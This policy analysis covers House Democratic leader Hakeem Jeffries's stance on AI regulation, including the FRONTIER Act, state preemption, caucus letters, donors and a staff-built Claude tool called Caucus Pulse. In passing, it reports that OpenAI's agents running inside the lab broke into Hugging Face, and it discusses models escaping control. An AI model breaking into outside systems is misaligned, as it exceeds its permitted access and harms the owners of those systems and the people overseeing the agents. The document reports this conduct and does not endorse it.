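By 3 December, Democrats had won 259 House seats in the November election, with three races undecided (Beeton, 2026, *Elections Have Consequences*). If the House elects Jeffries speaker, he will lead its largest Democratic majority since 1992 and decide which bills reach the floor.

AI is not prominent in his plans for a Democratic majority. In June he told reporters that the majority's first bill would focus on lowering costs, including energy costs, as E&E News reported in *Jeffries*. That bill could touch on data centres through electricity prices, but he did not say that it would. On 25 November he went through his agenda with Ben Meiselas of the media company MeidasTouch. MeidasTouch Network (2026) published a list of fifteen commitments for the first 100 days to one year of the new majority, none of which is on AI. They include stronger union rights, a higher minimum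 wage, a ban on share trading by members of Congress, and the reversal of cuts to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The official transcript, *Speaker-Designate Jeffries on Meidas Touch* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2026), shows that Meiselas read out measures and asked for something close to a yes or no on each, so the list reflects his choice of questions at least as much as what Jeffries chose to leave out. On 1 December Jeffries told reporters that the goal was "to clean up the mess and make a real difference", which could cover almost anything. Still, he had called AI urgent in September, and if he wanted it in the first 100 days, he had an easy opportunity to say so. His firmest known commitment for the new Congress is still the one he made in June, to restart the bipartisan process.

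Passing a bill would be easier in the House than in the Senate. Democrats will also control the Senate, where Schumer is due to become majority leader, but most bills there need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. Reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, needs only a simple majority, and Democrats plan to use it in the spring for health care and food assistance. It would be of little use for AI safety because senators can strike out provisions that have no real effect on spending or revenue. Money for a federal testing centre might survive, but a requirement that companies test their models probably would not.

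Trump could then veto whatever passed. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and two-thirds of the Senate. Even if Democrats won all three undecided House seats and stayed united, they would need 28 House Republicans.

Given these numbers, a bill that Trump might sign has a better chance. The obvious candidate is one making the audits in the September accord compulsory, since he signed a document that anticipated such a law. Republicans would probably ask for preemption in return, and Jeffries has not yet said whether he would agree.

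## How far do House Democrats and outside critics agree with him?

House Democrats largely share Jeffries's view that AI companies need binding rules. They disagree about whether federal rules should replace state laws. Several have sponsored or cosponsored bills, while he has not.

### Voluntary rules and state laws

Josh Gottheimer, a co-chair of the Democratic commission, was less critical of Trump's June 2026 order than Jeffries was. His office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) calls it "a step in the right direction" whose "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". Unlike Jeffries's remarks of the same day, the statement also includes a proposal specific enough for a committee to draft a law from. Gottheimer wanted developers to share models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create new bioweapons, with the government and operators of critical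 infrastructure before releasing them to the public.

Don Beyer expressed a similar view on 16 September. He, Lori Trahan, Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs each said voluntary self-audits by AI developers were not enough, according to Stan. The voluntary accord that Trump signed two weeks later partly addresses their complaint with a promise of outside auditors.

On preemption, Beyer had already given a fuller argument than Jeffries against Trump's December 2025 order. Jeffries said the president lacked the authority. Beyer said in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2025) that the order probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. He also thought blocking state laws would make Congress less likely to act, and called this the order's "unstated goal". Presumably companies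 that face dozens of state laws have a reason to accept a federal one, and would lose that reason if the state laws were blocked.

Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, objected to preemption by Congress itself. In *Ranking Member Raskin's Opening Statement at Hearing on Federal Preemption*, Raskin (2025) pointed out that 17 Republican governors had opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. He also responded to the argument about China, which Jeffries has mostly not addressed, saying it would be unwise to assume that the United States must "become more like China to compete with China".

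Gottheimer is more open to preemption. In December 2025 he said that House Democrats "are not against federal preemption bills, if they have appropriate carve-outs". The Revolving Door Project (2026), a watchdog group, criticized him for the remark.

These members may disagree less than they appear to. Beyer complained that Trump was removing state protections without providing federal ones. Doris Matsui of California made the same point in a letter (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025) that warned against blocking state laws "without any meaningful federal alternative in place". Raskin objected to "broad preemption". None of these objections rules out a narrow preemption clause in a strong federal law, and Jeffries has not ruled one out either.

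### The September letters

Rank-and-file members acted before their leaders did. *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported on 11 September that congressional leaders had mostly stayed silent on that week's warnings about AI. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, had drafted a letter asking Speaker Johnson to call the House back at once and keep it in session "until Congress advances meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". Trahan, Lieu and George Whitesides of California led the letter with him. Jeffries gave his ABC interview two days after the report.

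By 16 September, 107 House Democrats, about half of the caucus, had signed the letter. It named two bills, but only as examples. Jeffries was not one of the letter's four leaders, and it is unclear whether he signed it. A missing signature would not mean much, because a party leader can put a request to the speaker directly. Signing, however, would have linked him to the two bills.

Jeffries backed the request in public on 17 September with his deputies, Clark and Aguilar. Clark called AI safety "an American issue" and "a global issue". PBS News' *Jeffries calls on Republicans to stay in Washington* (2026) describes Jeffries as blasting House Republicans for leaving. Republican leaders had already sent members home on 16 September, a day early (Shutt, *US House leaves for campaign break without action on AI, affordability*, 2026), so the three Democrats were in effect asking them to come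 back.

Earlier that week, Johnson had cited the bipartisan task force's 2024 report as proof that Congress would not be "caught flat-footed", then said Congress could not yet turn the recommendations into law because "nobody in the room knows yet what that should look like". He said the companies should "self-police" because lawmakers were not inside the leading laboratories. His point about lawmakers' lack of information is fair, but it supports requiring the companies to report what they know, which Congress could do without settling every other question about AI.

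On 16 September, Trahan and Beyer led ten members, three of them Republicans, in a letter asking Johnson and Jeffries for "joint leadership" on an urgent response. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the signers, including Jay Obernolte, who chaired the bipartisan task force, and two of the Democratic commission's three main co-chairs, Lieu and Valerie Foushee. Gottheimer did not sign.

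The ten said that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven bills approved that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### The FRONTIER Act and other bills

Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would sort developers into tiers, with the heaviest duties on the largest. Developers in each tier would also have to meet the requirements of the tiers below it. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

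| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
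| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over 36 months | Retain a government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone build or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If such a risk were imminent, the secretary of commerce could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day.

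The bill would give Jeffries much of what he has asked for. It is bipartisan, its requirements are mandatory, and it covers AI systems running inside a developer's lab, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in, because the bill counts loss of control as a critical safety incident. The government would have had more difficulty justifying an emergency order, because it would have had to show an imminent risk of harm on the scale the bill sets. The bill would allow the government to stop particular models, but it would not slow AI development in general.

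The difficulty is again preemption, because the proposal would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, audits or incident reports related to catastrophic risk. The clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB-53 and the RAISE Act in New York, Jeffries's own state. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses and people who use AI. The clause is much narrower than the June draft's ban on state laws about AI development, but that ban would have ended after three years, and Trahan's summary mentions no end date for this one.

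The change has won over at least one critic. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticised the draft, now supports the bill, Trahan said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The Democratic commission's position is less clear. Its co-chairs opposed the draft only "as it currently stands", according to the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), wording that left room for them to support a revised version. Lieu then helped lead a letter that called the FRONTIER Act worth considering. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, and neither Lieu nor Jeffries is among them.

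Three other bills cover subjects that Jeffries has raised or avoided:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require all AI systems to keep some way for humans to slow them or shut them down.
- A bill from Liccardo and Kevin Kiley, a California independent, would set up coordination with China on the safety of frontier models, as the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo announced on 22 September.
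- A bill from Greg Casar of Texas, Foushee and Jacobs aims to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI, according to The Next Web.

Jeffries has no known position on any of these or on the FRONTIER Act. Liccardo's bill would be especially useful to him in answering the objection about China.

### Democrats who want to go further

Progressives have asked for more than audits. Semafor reported that Casar has promoted proposals ranging from a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to a tax on AI that would pay for a jobs programme. On 10 August, a month before Jeffries called for urgent action, Casar led a group of members who asked Johnson for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026).

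The clearest difference is over data centres. On 17 November, the day before the nomination vote, Jim McGovern of Massachusetts spoke at a news conference outside the Capitol calling for a national moratorium on AI data centres. Jeffries has neither supported nor rejected the idea. He says he wants to slow AI development, and a moratorium would be one way to do that, so he will need a reason if he rejects it. He could say that it would not affect models that companies train in existing data centres, or that households need fair electricity prices more than a construction ban.

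In March 2026 the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), a group of labour's allies in the House, also urged the commission to consult caucus members often and said that protecting workers "must be a central tenet" of federal AI policy. Jeffries has not made as firm a commitment on automation.

### Industry ties

Other critics object to Jeffries's choices for the commission. On 8 January 2026 the Revolving Door Project and eleven other advocacy groups wrote to him that they were "disappointed" by them. They said Zoe Lofgren had sided with Google against AI safety legislation in California and had financial interests in technology firms. They described Gottheimer as a former Microsoft employee with millions of dollars in the company's stock, and objected to his bill to deregulate banks' use of AI. They also said Lieu had warned against regulating quickly and Foushee had helped write an industry-friendly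 agenda for the New Democrat Coalition, a group of moderates. They asked Jeffries to appoint members with records of protecting consumers and workers.

It is unclear whether Jeffries or any of the four replied. Lofgren had offered a general defence a month earlier, at the commission's launch, saying that members needed to "educate themselves" and stay in touch with "academia, industry and other stakeholders" (the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren). Learning from an industry is reasonable when the subject is this technical, but it doesn't address a complaint about stock holdings.

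The commission has since acted better than the groups feared. They expected it to help weaken state regulation, but in June its three main co-chairs refused to support a draft that would have done so. Foushee has since sponsored the bill on unemployment, and Gottheimer has called for compulsory sharing of dangerous models. The framework that the commission is due to give Jeffries by the end of the year will be a larger test, because industry influence would matter most there.

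Campaign money has drawn similar complaints. In April, Tech Oversight (2026) asked five House Democrats, including Gottheimer, Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, to disavow support from Leading the Future, a super PAC that has backed candidates who favour light rules and one national standard. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Liccardo later drafted the recess letter and Subramanyam sponsored the FRONTIER Act, so the PAC's support did not stop either from seeking regulation. A sceptic could reply that the FRONTIER Act would bring a single national standard closer.

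Jeffries has his own donors in technology. Truthout, a progressive news site, reported his warnings about AI alongside donations of $150,000 from executives at Anduril, a defence technology company, and $44,300 from an executive at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, as Mesa reports. The donations don't show that the donors changed his position. In February he attacked the Pentagon over AI surveillance, which a politician trying to please military contractors would be unlikely to do.

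Jeffries's approach has also won praise from people who want less regulation. Steidler's *A Salute to Hakeem Jeffries' Wise AI Stand*, written for the Lexington Institute, a free-market think tank, called the commission's launch a "welcome tonic" after Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a data-centre moratorium. Steidler was pleased that Jeffries had spoken warmly about American companies and AI's benefits. He also cited a June 2025 survey in which 68 per cent said the technology industry's innovations helped strengthen the economy, though that question was not about AI.

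The advocacy groups and Steidler largely agreed that the launch showed a party leader on good terms with the industry, but disagreed about whether to welcome that. Both judgements are now out of date. Steidler praised Jeffries before Jeffries called for slower AI development, and would probably be less enthusiastic today.

### Caucus Pulse

In November 2026 The Washington Sun found the source code of Caucus Pulse, the program that one of Jeffries's staff had built with Claude, in a public online repository. According to Mesa's summary of the Sun's account, the program went through 114,647 posts, mostly by House lawmakers and journalists, over about six weeks. It tracked factions among House Democrats, flagged racist attacks on Jeffries and logged which members defended him.

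After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, the program produced a memo recommending that Jeffries pursue "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". It also suggested that he avoid echoing Coxon's concerns because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats.

Jeffries's office denied that he knew of the program or used its material. His spokesperson, Christie Stephenson, said the staff member had used no official resources and that the office was handling the matter internally.

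His conduct fits that denial reasonably well. He ignored the more damaging half of the advice when he took up Coxon's warning on national television and demanded votes on AI safeguards. He has not backed a bill, which is consistent with the memo's advice, but he had not backed one before September either. The memo treated a company's donations as a reason to keep quiet about safety, which would be embarrassing if he had followed it, but there is no evidence that he did.

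Using AI does not conflict with regulating it. Jeffries had said in June that Democrats should use AI to reach voters, and several experts told Mesa they saw no real contradiction as long as offices were open about using it. Jeffries's office fell short of that openness, since members learned from a newspaper that a program there had been sorting them into factions.

### The nomination vote and public opinion

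The Sun's report appeared the day after House Democrats nominated Jeffries for speaker by 251 votes to 11. The vote was a strong endorsement of his leadership but almost no evidence of support for his approach to AI. *Hakeem Jeffries on Track For Speaker Nomination in Wednesday Vote* (Popli, 2026) reports that he had no declared challenger, and he had just led the party to a large majority. McGovern's allies and Gottheimer's could both vote for him without agreeing about data centres or state laws. The ballot was secret, so nobody can tell whether AI influenced the 11 votes he did not get.

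Polls show that Democratic voters are uneasy about AI. In June, Pew found that 56 per cent of Democrats and about half of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The figure for Democrats was 46 per cent in 2023. Polling cited by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to labour unions, found that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans favoured keeping existing rules on AI security.

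Judging by these figures, Jeffries seems safe in calling for rules, even with many Republican voters. But the surveys included no questions about Jeffries, and a voter worried about AI could want Trahan's audits, McGovern's moratorium or Casar's tax. The surveys also don't show whether Democratic voters would give up their states' AI laws to get a federal one.
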